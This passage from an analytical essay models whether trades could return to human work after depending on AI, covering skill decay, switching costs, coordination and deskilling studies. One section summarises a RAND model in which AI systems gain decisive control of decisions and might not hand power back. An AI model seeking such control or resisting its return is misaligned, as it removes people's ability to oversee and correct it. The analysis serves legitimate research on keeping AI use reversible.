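A retraining program would therefore make a return possible at higher values of $b$, because it speeds up relearning. An AI tool designed to keep its users engaged in the work would slow forgetting. This would give a population more time before it becomes dependent, but would not help one that had already lost its skills.

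### Who still has the skill

Average skill is a poor guide to whether a population can return. Lambiotte compares populations in which 70% of people use AI, and average skill and $b$ are both 0.6. If everyone working without AI is an expert, along with 43% of the AI users, the population returns. If only 13% of those working without AI are experts but 80% of the AI users are, everyone ends up using AI.

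This happens because AI users' skills don't affect what they earn. Others copy experts who work without AI because those experts earn a lot, but they have no such reason to copy experts who use AI, who are also forgetting how to do the work. In this comparison, the same skill influences the outcome about three times as much when the person who has it works without AI.

Two freight trades with the same number of experienced dispatchers could therefore have very different prospects of returning to human dispatching. In one, a minority of brokers still employ dispatchers to arrange loads and other brokers can see the results, while in the other, former dispatchers supervise AI systems. A survey that counted only experienced staff would miss this difference.

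### How a temporary advantage can lock people in

An AI vendor's introductory discount can temporarily raise the benefit of AI, $b$. To simulate this, Lambiotte starts with a population that mostly works without AI when $b$ is 0.6, raises $b$ to 1.2 for a time, and then returns it to 0.6. In this version, people choose a method at random in 2% of their reviews, so there are always a few AI users for others to copy.

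When the advantage lasted 15 weeks, no simulated population kept using AI after the advantage ended. At 16 weeks, 30% of populations did, and from 17 weeks, all of them did. In those extra weeks, enough people adopted AI and lost enough skill that working without it no longer looked attractive.

The random choices also make both thresholds less extreme. Adoption takes off at 0.82 instead of 1, and the population returns at 0.48 instead of 0.32. "Locked in" here means that most people still used AI 400 weeks after the advantage ended. Random choices would eventually end lock-in for any finite population of this kind, though it might take a very long time.

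Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost that grows the longer people use AI before leaving it. For a firm, it would appear in k as higher spending on rehiring and training. A firm that measured k soon after adopting AI could therefore badly underestimate the cost of returning five years later.

### Average skill exaggerates the trap

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model but adds a penalty for crowding, because people's work becomes more alike and loses value as more of them use similar AI tools. In the paper's main example, the penalty is 0.25 when everyone uses AI.

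In a first, simplified version of the model, people who work without AI all have the population's average skill. Adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises to about 0.925, then stays high until the benefit falls to about 0.325. This gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis, which also occurs in Dixit's model of a single firm.

The gap is much narrower when Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill. Adoption then jumps at about 0.96 and falls back at about 0.79. People who work without AI stay more skilled than average, so human work keeps much of its value even when most of the population has forgotten how to do it. A model based on average skill leaves this out, so it makes dependence look far harder to reverse.

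The 0.325 figure is close to Lambiotte's 0.32 only by coincidence, because Lambiotte's figure includes no crowding and already tracks individuals. The better comparison is with 0.79. In that example, skills adapt about as fast as people change their way of working, so $\rho$ is about 1 and Lambiotte's simple formula gives a return threshold of 0.5. Crowding adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75, and random switching accounts for most of the remaining difference. The two models therefore largely agree. The trap's width depends mainly on how long people stick with one way of working compared with how long they need to relearn.

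When people rarely change how they work, the population also splits into experts and people who can barely do the work unaided, whereas frequent change leaves most people with middling skills. Frigerio and colleagues regard this split as a separate harm from lock-in because it increases inequality. The split could help a general return, though, because a few real experts can teach others, while a large number of half-skilled people may not be able to.

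Their other surprising result is that more varied AI output would make widespread use harder to reverse. More variety would reduce crowding, and cutting the crowding penalty from 0.25 to 0.10 hardly changes when people adopt AI but lowers the return point from 0.79 to 0.65. This isn't necessarily a reason to want repetitive AI, since people may be staying with it because its work is worth more.

### When nobody is left to teach

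Lambiotte and Frigerio and colleagues assume that anyone who practises will regain full skill, and that skill grows fastest when it is lowest. This is plausible for a dispatcher returning to a job they once knew, but less plausible for a trade whose experienced workers have retired, because beginners then have nobody to learn from.

Battu instead assumes that capacity is harder to rebuild when little of it remains, since rebuilding takes mentors, working routines and a base of existing competence. With the numbers in Battu's illustration, and with $e$ for the amount of exploration people do, capacity changes as

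$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 4e\,z^2(1-z) - (1-e)\,z$$

The first term is learning, which is close to zero when $z$ is small because $z$ is squared. The second is decay. Without AI, $e$ is 0.85. As AI replaces exploration, $e$ falls, and below 0.5 no positive level of capacity can sustain itself.

In this illustration, giving up AI restores $e$ to 0.85, but if capacity $z$ has already fallen below about 0.05, it keeps shrinking anyway. A society that had lost 90% of its maximum capacity would still recover on its own after giving up AI. Only a nearly total loss would be permanent without outside help, such as apprenticeships. Other parameter values could raise the threshold, but Battu has not estimated any from data.

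Battu also explains why the loss could go unnoticed. Low capacity does little harm while tasks stay familiar, so output figures from a normal year would not reveal it. But it makes an organization much less likely to escape an obsolete routine. In the model, the escape rate depends exponentially on $-1/z$. Roughly, if an organization had a 10% chance of escaping in some short period, halving its capacity would cut that chance to 1%.

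Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim about permanence. They track human capability $H$ and the share of tasks delegated to AI, $D$:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

People learn from the tasks they still do and forget in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation rises when AI's capability, $K$, exceeds people's own, and social pressure speeds it up. The number 0.01 stands for the ability to learn from almost nothing.

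In simulations of 100 people, human capability stays above 0.8 while $K$ is below 0.8, but falls to 0.59 when $K$ is 0.85, 0.16 when $K$ is 0.90 and 0.05 when $K$ is 0.95. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox because a modest improvement in AI causes a large loss of human ability. Working without AI on some tasks reduces the loss. When $K$ is 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided raises their long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full capability. A 40% requirement raises it to 0.528.

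Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their supporting figure, a recovery time of $1/(0.01\alpha)$, or $100/\alpha$, assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the very start. In their equation, learning accelerates as capability returns, so a society that stopped delegating completely would get from nothing to half its full capability in about $4.6/\alpha$. This could still take centuries if $\alpha$ were as low as 0.013 a year, the value they fit to scores from PISA, an international school test. PISA assesses a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so it can't measure how fast anyone relearns a forgotten skill.

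The tests also provide much of the paper's evidence that its equations fit real data. Park and colleagues use internet adoption as a measure of delegation in 15 countries, and their equations closely match 102 test scores. But they acknowledge that curricula, demographic change and the pandemic could also have affected scores. They say current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay but not the existence of a critical threshold.

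In all four models, going back can be harder than adopting AI, but the reasons differ. For Lambiotte and for Frigerio and colleagues, the main obstacle is that people returning to unaided work do badly at first and give up, which better support during relearning would address. For Battu and for Park and colleagues, the trade may also lack the skills needed to teach, and someone would have to rebuild those before ordinary practice could work.

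### What the models leave out

The agents in these models are mostly individuals, and they are less able to plan than a firm. Lambiotte's holdouts copy whoever currently earns more, even if a few more weeks of practice would have made them better off.

Someone who planned ahead could start with no skill and commit to working without AI for good. With an interest rate of $r$, this would pay whenever

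$$b < \frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_H + r}$$

With interest at 10% a year, the threshold is about 0.99 if skills adapt over five weeks and 0.67 if they take five years, compared with Lambiotte's 0.32. Much of the trap in Lambiotte's model therefore comes from people giving up too soon. Firms can avoid this by paying staff while they relearn, if they can withstand months or years of lower output while their competitors keep using AI.

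The models also leave out hiring. A dependent population in the models has to relearn the work person by person, whereas a broker can recruit a practised dispatcher within weeks. The models therefore describe one firm's return poorly, but they describe a whole trade's return better, because a trade cannot fix a general shortage of skilled workers by recruiting.

Lambiotte, Frigerio and colleagues, and Battu do not calibrate their models to data. Lambiotte uses a week as the unit of time only as an example. If people reconsidered once a year, the 16 periods of temporary advantage would last 16 years. Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating $\rho$ by comparing how long people stay with one way of working and how quickly their unpractised skills fade, but they have not done this for any occupation.

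All these models produce their worst results when AI replaces practice. AI can also support practice, for example by asking a trainee for a diagnosis before giving its own. In Battu's model, people become more adaptable the more they use a tool that increases exploration. Lambiotte considers AI whose results depend partly on the user's skill, so that experts get more out of it. In a version with both crowding and random choices, the range of $b$ in which a population can get stuck shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 as this dependence grows. Delegation would thus be much less risky for a freight trade whose AI systems worked best with experienced dispatchers.

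### Evidence that people lose skills

Experiments have found that people often do worse after AI help ends, although most of these studies are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave some participants AI help with reading comprehension problems and then took it away. On the last three problems, the 85 people who had used AI solved 76% on average, compared with 89% for the 83 who had never had it. The AI users also skipped more problems, which suggests that some of the gap came from lower motivation, which might recover faster than a lost skill.

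In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu and colleagues studied people solving logic puzzles. In a final round without AI, those who had earlier asked for its help gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking for help, but participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker players asked more often. AI users also did worse without AI than their assisted scores suggested, so a firm that judged its fallback staff by their assisted work could overestimate how well they would do without it.

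One experiment found no clear loss of skill after people used AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compared 111 people who had AI help in a game with 100 who did not. The helped group finished the assisted round with an average of 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for the others. In later rounds without AI, the groups did not reliably differ. But among 97 AI users, those who had done better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307). AI users also rated their own unaided success more highly than the comparison group rated theirs.

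How much skill people lose seems to depend heavily on the tool's design. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received feedback on how they were using AI did about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had access to AI. The paper notes that tools that hold back answers have prevented losses but have not yet left people more skilled than if they had learned without AI.

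These studies mostly measure what people learn, or how hard they try, over a short period, and provide little evidence about professionals who already know their work. In the best-known study of professionals, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in several centres. After AI became routine, the share of unaided procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

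*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the objections to this result. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomized trial found that the same class of AI didn't improve detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people may become less capable without AI, but that the field evidence is thin and earlier technologies give reason to doubt it.

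None of these studies measured how quickly people relearn skills after relying on AI for a long time, although relearning speed sets the return threshold in Lambiotte's model. They also tested only people who had used AI themselves. But a trade could lose the skills it needs to work without AI by no longer hiring beginners as its experts retire, even if those experts have forgotten nothing.

### Firms that stop learning about alternatives

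A return also requires managers who know enough about the alternatives to judge whether going back would be profitable. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, models how this knowledge could fail to develop. In the model, every firm in a market lets its own AI agent choose its business model, meaning what the firm does and the resources it uses. The agent may have billions of options. It picks the one it expects to perform best, observes the result and updates its forecasts, but it never sees what the other options would have earned.

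The paper proves that such a market eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent chooses the option that looks best and predicts its results almost perfectly. The agent's forecasts for options it has never tried can still be wrong, and nothing corrects them.

In one example, two firms sell the same product and can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. If both produce 22.5, each earns about 1,013. A firm that raised its output to 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125. But each agent initially estimates that it will earn 837 from producing 22.5 and 778 from producing 30, so it chooses 22.5. The good results reinforce that choice, so the agent never tries 30 and never corrects its estimate for 30, which was far too low.

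The firms benefit from this mistake, since they would earn only 900 each if both produced 30. Their customers pay more as a result. The firms may keep launching new products, so an outsider might not notice that they have stopped trying new business models.

A manager could restart the learning by adding an option the agent had not considered. The paper finds that managers often have good reason not to. Searching for a new option costs money, any gain comes only after the market has settled again, and the disruption could make a comfortable market fiercely competitive. In the model, a manager who thinks fierce competition is at least as likely as a return to high profits never searches. Firms that can raise money cheaply are more willing to wait for the gains.

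The paper assumes that only people can sense that the list of options is incomplete. It bases this partly on older results in which AI did much worse than people on abstract reasoning puzzles. AI systems have since become much better at these puzzles, and the paper leaves open whether people will keep this advantage. Future AI agents might therefore look beyond their lists without a manager's help. They might also run more experiments than the paper allows for, although it already assumes that agents experiment whenever they expect to gain from it.

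The same problem could affect a broker whose AI system runs the whole business. The system would have a very accurate estimate of what automated bidding earns, but its estimate for human dispatchers might date from before customers, routes and prices changed. The broker could improve that estimate by giving dispatchers a random sample of loads each month, which would also keep them in practice. But the trial would only show how dispatchers perform while customers still buy from machines, not what dispatchers would earn after the rest of the trade had also gone back to using people.

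## Modelling society's capacity to return separately from firms' switching costs

A trial of human dispatchers could help a freight broker estimate its own switching cost, k, but not what it would take for the whole trade to return to them. A formal model therefore needs separate quantities for a firm's return and a whole trade's return. A model that uses one number for both will misclassify some stuck trades as safe, and some that could easily return as stuck.

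### How a single number misleads

The freight brokers might be unable to return even though their k is only 1. An analyst who looked only at k, and judged that a trade can return if k is below 5, would miss this. A broker that returned alone would earn 11 instead of 16, so none of them wants to go first. Even if they all agreed to return, there might be enough dispatchers for only a tenth of the jobs.

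The analyst can also make the opposite mistake, because k describes a firm that returns alone. Imagine another trade of 1,000 firms in which k is 10. A firm returning alone would pay 9 for a new training course, since the old courses have closed, and 1 for everything else. The analyst would call this trade stuck. But if 419 firms returned together and shared one course, each would pay about 1.02. With the same earnings as in the brokers' game, the critical share would be 41.9%, compared with the brokers' 41.7%.

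Some published models include a cost that resembles k but measures something else. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a single switching cost, $s$, for customers tied to an AI provider. When $s$ is high, a customer that discovers a fault can do little about it, so the provider has less reason to fix it. A broker might find it ruinously expensive to change AI vendors but cheap to rehire dispatchers, so $s$ would be high and k low.

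*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner who does some tasks unaided and others with AI, and adds a cost $\lambda$ to each AI-assisted task. This cost, which could be a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before delegating, has the same effect as making the AI worse. If the AI's skill is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, its loss is $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$. An added cost of 0.08 raises the loss to 0.09, so the learner treats the AI as if its skill were only 0.7. Learners then keep their own skill from a wider range of starting points. Because $\lambda$ applies to every delegated task, raising it protects human work. A firm pays its switching cost k only once, when it stops delegating, so raising k makes human work harder to restore.

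### A model with two levels

The model below is illustrative, uses invented numbers and does not come from a published paper. It keeps k for the firm and adds four quantities for the system. The trade has 1,000 firms, and each needs 50 workers to operate without AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | What one firm pays to return while the others stay with AI | 1 |
| $y^*$ | Critical share of firms that must return together | 5/12 |
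| $S$ | Fallback stock, counted here only in qualified workers | 5,000 |
| $R$ | Workers that training adds each year | 2,000 |
| $\pi$ | Chance that some body can get the critical share of firms to move together | 0.5 |

The time that a return needs is

$$T_{\text{need}} = \frac{50{,}000\,y^* - S}{R}$$

or zero if there are already enough workers. Society can return if this is shorter than the time available, $T_{\text{avail}}$, and if somebody organizes the move. The chance of a return is therefore $\pi$ when there is enough time and zero when there is not. The time available depends on the reason for returning. It might be the notice that an AI vendor gives before closing, or the period for which customers can tolerate a dangerous fault.

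With these numbers, the critical group needs about 20,833 workers. The trade has 5,000, so it must train 15,833 more, which takes about 7.9 years. If the vendor gives five years' notice, the trade cannot return in time, even though each firm's own switching cost is low.

A government that subsidized each firm's changeover would be spending money on the wrong obstacle. Even if the return were free for every firm (k = 0), the critical share would fall to 1/3 and training the workers would still take 5.8 years. Any one of three other changes would shorten the wait to five years: a fallback stock of 10,833 workers, a training rate of 3,167 a year, or a network effect of 2.5 instead of 6, which would cut the critical share to 30%.

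If newly qualified workers taught others, so that each year's trainees equalled 40% of the pool, the trade would grow from 5,000 workers to 20,833 in about 4.2 years, within the five-year deadline. Starting from 1,000 workers, it would take about nine years.

The organizing body could be a regulator that orders a return, or a large customer or trade association that persuades firms to attempt one. Persuasion works only if each firm becomes confident enough that the others will follow. Having several possible organizers is better than having one if they can act separately. If three bodies each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, but if all three need the same minister's approval, it may stay close to 30%.

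The organizer also affects the training rate, because few people will train for jobs that may never exist. A believable date for the return would attract trainees, but an association that waited for enough dispatchers before setting a date might wait indefinitely.

### The four combinations

System capacity can be low or high whether k is low or high. In each case below, the trade trains 2,000 workers a year and has five years to return.

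| Firm's k | System capacity | Time needed | Chance of a joint return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1 | High: 15,000 workers, $\pi$ = 0.8 | 2.9 years | 80% |
| Low: 1 | Low: 5,000 workers, $\pi$ = 0.1 | 7.9 years | 0 |
| High: 10, of which firms can share 9 | High: 15,000 workers, $\pi$ = 0.8 | 3.0 years | 80% |
| High: 10, none of it shared | Low: 5,000 workers, $\pi$ = 0.1 | No group is large enough | 0 |

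Customer-service centres might have a low k and a high system capacity if callers still use the telephone and companies have kept their supervisors. The freight brokers also have a low k, but their system capacity is low.

Local tax offices could have a high k and a high system capacity. An office that went back to human assessors on its own would need its own training and an exemption from automated filing, but the finance ministry could train assessors for every office and then change the filing rules for all of them on a single day.

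In the remaining combination, each firm's process is different, so firms have nothing to share, and the experts who understood the old work have retired. The analyst who judged trades by k alone would be right about this trade and the customer-service centres, but wrong about the freight brokers and the tax offices.

The two levels are not fully independent, because k helps determine the critical share. In the brokers' game, a k above 8 that firms cannot share pushes the critical share past 100%, so no group is large enough for returning to pay within a year. If firms looked ten years ahead, they would treat a cost of 10 as 1 a year, ignoring interest. The critical share would then be 5/12 again, but firms would still lack the workers they need to return.

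### Sectors that cannot switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) comes closer to modelling system capacity, because its model covers whether whole sectors can return. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster strikes while sector $i$ is using the new technology, there is a probability $\eta_i$ that the sector cannot switch back, with the outcome drawn separately for each sector. The paper gives the example of schools, which might find it impossible to withdraw chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

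Before any disaster, it is best for society that a sector use the new technology only if

$$\alpha_i Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta_i\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i-\alpha_i)\,Q_N}{r-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is today's gain in output. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha_i$ measures how well the new one suits sector $i$. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology. It depends on the current belief $\mu$ that a disaster will ever happen, the yearly rate $\lambda$ at which it arrives if it is coming, and the damage $\delta_i$ in sector $i$. The growth rates $g_N$ and $g_O$ and the discount rate $r$ convert future losses into present value. As years pass without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and more sectors should adopt the new technology.

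Because $\eta_i$ multiplies the whole right side, a sector certain to be able to switch back would have no reason to delay adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, $\eta$ is 0.5 in every sector, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it improves by 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

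The same formula shows how much the ability to return affects adoption. With 2.6% growth and $\eta$ at 0.5, about 29% of sectors should be using the new technology after 30 years. Halving $\eta$ to 0.25 raises that share to about 73%. People who want rapid AI adoption therefore have a reason to pay for fallback workers and procedures, provided these make a return more likely.

Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is higher in sectors where $\eta_i$ is higher and where firms ignore more of the harm. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the sectors with the greatest potential for harm from using the new technology until it looks safer.

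$\eta$ is seriously limited as a model of system capacity because it stays the same however many sectors adopt the technology and however long they have used it. It therefore leaves out shrinking skills and competition for the same workers. Suppose instead that $\eta$ equalled the share of sectors using the new technology. A disaster would then trap 4% of all sectors at 20% adoption and 64% at 80% adoption, compared with 10% and 40% when $\eta$ is fixed at 0.5. Each new adopter would also make return harder for the others, an externality that Acemoglu and Lensman's tax does not cover.

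Separate draws for each sector also mean that about half of the adopting sectors can always switch back after a disaster. If all of them relied on the same engineers, a disaster might trap nearly all of them or almost none. This would not change the policy chosen by Acemoglu and Lensman's planner, because the planner cares only about average results, but it would matter to anyone who especially wanted to avoid the worst case.

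Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no coordination problem either. Each sector has one representative firm, which can switch back at no cost when return is possible. They assume the damage the firm suffers is large enough that it always wants to return. They acknowledge that without this assumption, firms in some sectors that could switch back would keep using the technology.

### Who can decide to return

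An organizer needs the authority to act, and AI may already have a part in its decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organization RAND, model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, and minimal if it would lose that power without any one of them. They propose three metrics:

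- the distribution of decisive coalitions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many members are human.

In a trade association whose five-member committee decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, the AI systems can outvote the people, and no group of people can decide anything without an AI system's support. The minimal size is three throughout, so the change shows up in the composition metric but not in the size metric.

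According to Moon and Boudreaux, people can lose influence when organizations remove them from decisions, give AI systems a share of the deciding power, or let AI systems choose which options people see. In the last case, the committee might still have five human members, but a return to human dispatchers would never appear on its agenda, and counting votes would not show that people had lost influence.

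The model has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also meet this definition, so it describes a loss of agency to AI only when the coalition's composition shows that AI systems control it. The definition also does not explain why nobody could leave this state. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex.

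Boudreaux's reasons concern different parts of the two-level model. Whether AI systems would hand back power affects the organizer's chance, $\pi$. Lost skills reduce the fallback stock and the training rate, while the cost of removal belongs partly in $k$. The coalition metrics provide evidence mainly about $\pi$, since an association could have five human members with full authority and still be unable to find 20,833 dispatchers.

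In the interview, Moon and Boudreaux also suggest tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. These trends would show how far delegation had gone. To find out whether it could be undone, they recommend that organizations "benchmark reversibility capacity", that is, assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and ways for people to deliberate. RAND is also developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to test how new AI models affect human decisions.

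### Why firms' own assessments do not add up

Adding up firms' assessments of their own ability to return could mislead a regulator. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 firms report that they could each find 50 workers within six months, and the other 400 say they could not return because their customers accept only automated bids. By this count, 60% of the trade could return, well above the critical share of 42%.

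The 600 firms would need 30,000 workers, but they have all counted the same 5,000 people, so at most 100 firms could return at once. Each firm may have answered truthfully, since it could hire 50 people if the other firms stayed with AI.

The 400 firms that said no may have been too pessimistic, for a similar reason. They assumed customers would keep their automated systems even if much of the trade returned. The total therefore overstates the supply of workers and may also overstate the loss of business. These two errors need not cancel out.

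To avoid double counting, an auditor has to count people instead of firms' claims on them. A group of firms can staff its return only if every set of firms within it can draw on at least 50 different people per firm. Two firms that list the same 60 former dispatchers both pass when the auditor checks them separately, but together they need 100 people and have only 60.

An auditor could merge firms' lists of backup staff to find people named by more than one firm, or ask each firm what it would do if all its competitors started hiring in the same month. A joint exercise would be a stronger test, because firms would have to call their backup staff on the same day. The auditor should also check whether firms are relying on the same training colleges, staffing agencies and consultants. A college with 200 places cannot take 200 trainees from each of ten firms at once.

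Exclusive contracts would make a single firm's assessment more reliable but would not enlarge the pool. If one broker pays 50 former dispatchers to remain available only to it, the other brokers have 50 fewer people to call on. The trade as a whole gains only if the payments keep people in practice who would otherwise have left.

### Groups of firms that can return by themselves

The whole trade need not return at once, because firms deal with some partners much more than with others. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) analysed coordination games in which each player deals with a limited set of neighbours and has to use the same method with all of them. A player adopts a method when at least a share $q$ of its neighbours use it. If the brokers' earnings depended on their own trading partners instead of the whole trade, $q$ would be 5/12 when $k$ is 1.

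Morris calls a group $p$-cohesive if at least a share $p of each member's neighbours are in the group. A group can stay with one method while everyone else uses the other if the group is $q$-cohesive and the rest of the population is $(1-q)$-cohesive. *Contagion* (Morris, 1997), a working paper that preceded the article, gives an example in which players belong to families of four and each deals with the other three members and one outsider.

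A broker, a haulier, a warehouse and a manufacturer in the same port could form such a family. If all four went back to arranging loads by telephone, three quarters of each firm's partners would use the same method, above the 5/12 it needs. They could keep doing so even if every other port used AI. But the change would not spread to their outside partners, because each of those would have only one partner in four that had gone back.

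In other networks, a small group can start a general return. Morris defines the contagion threshold as the largest $q$ at which a method can spread from a finite group to the whole population. His results give the following outcomes for the brokers' game.

| Who deals with whom | Contagion threshold | Spreads when k = 1 ($q$ = 42%)? | Spreads when k = 0 ($q$ = 33%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each firm dealing with one on either side | 50% | Yes | Yes |
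| Grid, each firm dealing with its 4 nearest | 25% | No | No |
| Grid, each firm dealing with its 8 nearest | 37.5% | No | Yes |
| Grid, each firm dealing with its 48 nearest | 43.75% | Yes | Yes |
| Supply pyramid, each firm with 3 suppliers below it | 25% | No | No |

Lowering k from 1 to zero changes whether the return spreads in only one of these networks. In the chain and the largest grid it spreads at either value, and in the smallest grid and the pyramid it stops even when switching is free. The same subsidy could therefore start a general return in one trade but affect only the subsidized firms in another.

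Tightly linked groups cause the obstruction. If every member of a group that uses AI has more than 7/12 of its partners inside the group, no member will ever have enough returning partners to return too, whatever happens elsewhere. Morris finds that methods spread most easily when interaction is fairly uniform and a player's neighbours tend to deal with each other, so that the number of players within a few steps grows slowly.

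He also proves that the contagion threshold never exceeds one half. In the brokers' game, $q$ is above one half whenever $k$ is above 2, however strong the network effect. So when $k$ is above 2, a return cannot spread from firm to firm in any network of this kind. A joint return is still possible, because an organizer could move enough firms at the same time.

Groups also ease the shortage of workers. The whole critical share needs 20,833 dispatchers, but a family of four firms needs only 200. The trade's 5,000 qualified workers could staff 25 such families immediately, and newly trained workers could staff ten more each year. Even if the whole trade could not return within five years, it might still keep some self-sufficient groups that work without AI and train people for the others.

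Morris's results assume an infinite population, links that matter equally to both sides, and firms that use one method with every partner. A broker that could use dispatchers for some customers and AI for others would find it easier to return gradually. A supplier that depends heavily on one large customer might be unable to return even if most of its smaller customers had done so.

The share needed to leave a method can also be very different from the share needed to adopt it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of language-model agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word, then added committed agents that always used a rival word. In one population, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

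Flint and colleagues also found that a population could sometimes switch to a difficult word more easily by adopting a third word first, although fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct change. Something similar might work for a trade if customers first accepted both automated and telephone bids. The agents were choosing among arbitrary words and had no staff, customers or switching costs, so the percentages do not carry over to firms. But the experiment gives a reason to measure the critical share for return directly, instead of inferring it from how easily firms adopted AI.

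### An experiment to test the distinction

An agent-based simulation, in which each firm follows its own rules and interacts with the others, could test whether society's capacity to return needs to be modelled separately from firms' switching costs. It would start with 1,000 firms that all use AI, when AI work earns 13 on its merits and human work earns 12. The value of AI work would then fall to 10. Every three months, each firm would compare what it expects to earn from each method, given what its trading partners are doing. A firm that wanted to return to human work would have to hire 50 workers from a pool shared by all firms.

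| What the experiment varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Firm-level switching cost, k | 0.5, 1, 3, 10 |
| Part of k that returning firms can share | None, 90% |
| Fallback stock of workers | 5,000, 15,000, 50,000 |
| Workers trained each year | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 |
| Share of firms an organizer can move together | None, 25%, 50% |
| Trading network | Random links, tightly linked groups |

This gives 432 combinations, or 43,200 runs if each is repeated 100 times. In every combination, the researcher should also have one firm return alone. The cost of that return should depend on k and hardly at all on the fallback stock. If the stock affected this cost, perhaps because scarce workers demanded higher pay, the experiment would not be varying the two levels independently.

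Each run should record:

- the share of firms that have returned after five years
- the time taken to reach the critical share
- the number of jobs that firms could not fill
- the earnings that firms lost during the change
- the share still working without AI five years after the organizer withdraws.

The last measure would separate a coordination game from a prisoner's dilemma.

The simulation must also give firms enough time to respond. Lambiotte raised and then lowered the benefit of AI in simulations of 10,000 people. When the benefit changed slowly, adoption rose above half at a benefit of 0.86 and fell below half at 0.45. When it changed about thirty times faster, the figures were 1.11 and 0.19. A researcher who changes the benefit too quickly could therefore mistake slow reactions for lock-in. The researcher should also repeat some runs with 10,000 firms, because Flint and colleagues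 found that tipping points in small populations can vary substantially between runs.

The main analysis would compare how well different sets of variables predict a joint return in runs set aside for testing. Lambiotte made a similar comparison for skills. In one set of simulations, always guessing the most common outcome was right 71.4% of the time, and predicting from the population's average skill was right 85.6% of the time. Predicting from the average skill of AI users, the average skill of non-users and the spread of skill among non-users was right 96.7% of the time. Repeated runs from the same starting conditions predicted outcomes about equally well, at 96.5%, which left little for other variables to explain.

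The distinction would be unnecessary if k alone predicted joint returns about as well as the full set of variables across all networks and staffing levels. It would be justified if trades with the same k regularly had different outcomes, and the stock, training rate, organizer and network accounted for most of the difference.

If a simulation's rules prevent firms from returning without 50 workers, the number of workers will almost certainly affect the results. A fair test needs versions in which firms could overcome the shortage by raising wages to attract people from other trades, training staff in advance, using AI for part of the work, or redesigning the job to take 20 people instead of 50. If these responses removed most of the effect of the fallback stock, a model of that trade could leave it out.

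Even a clear result would apply only to simulated trades, where the researcher sets k and system capacity independently. In real trades, the two may be correlated, since a shortage of experts makes hiring expensive whether one firm is hiring or all of them are. If measurements across many trades showed that the two were nearly always closely correlated, k would be an adequate practical guide to system capacity, although it would still measure something different. Nobody has yet collected such measurements for delegation to AI.

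## Sectors that went back together, and rules that keep a return possible

The clearest cases of whole sectors returning to an older method involve simpler technologies than AI. American election offices replaced nearly all their paperless voting machines with equipment that leaves a paper record. Since 2021, Sweden has passed laws to keep cash usable in case people need it, though the country hasn't returned to cash.

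### Paper ballots in the United States

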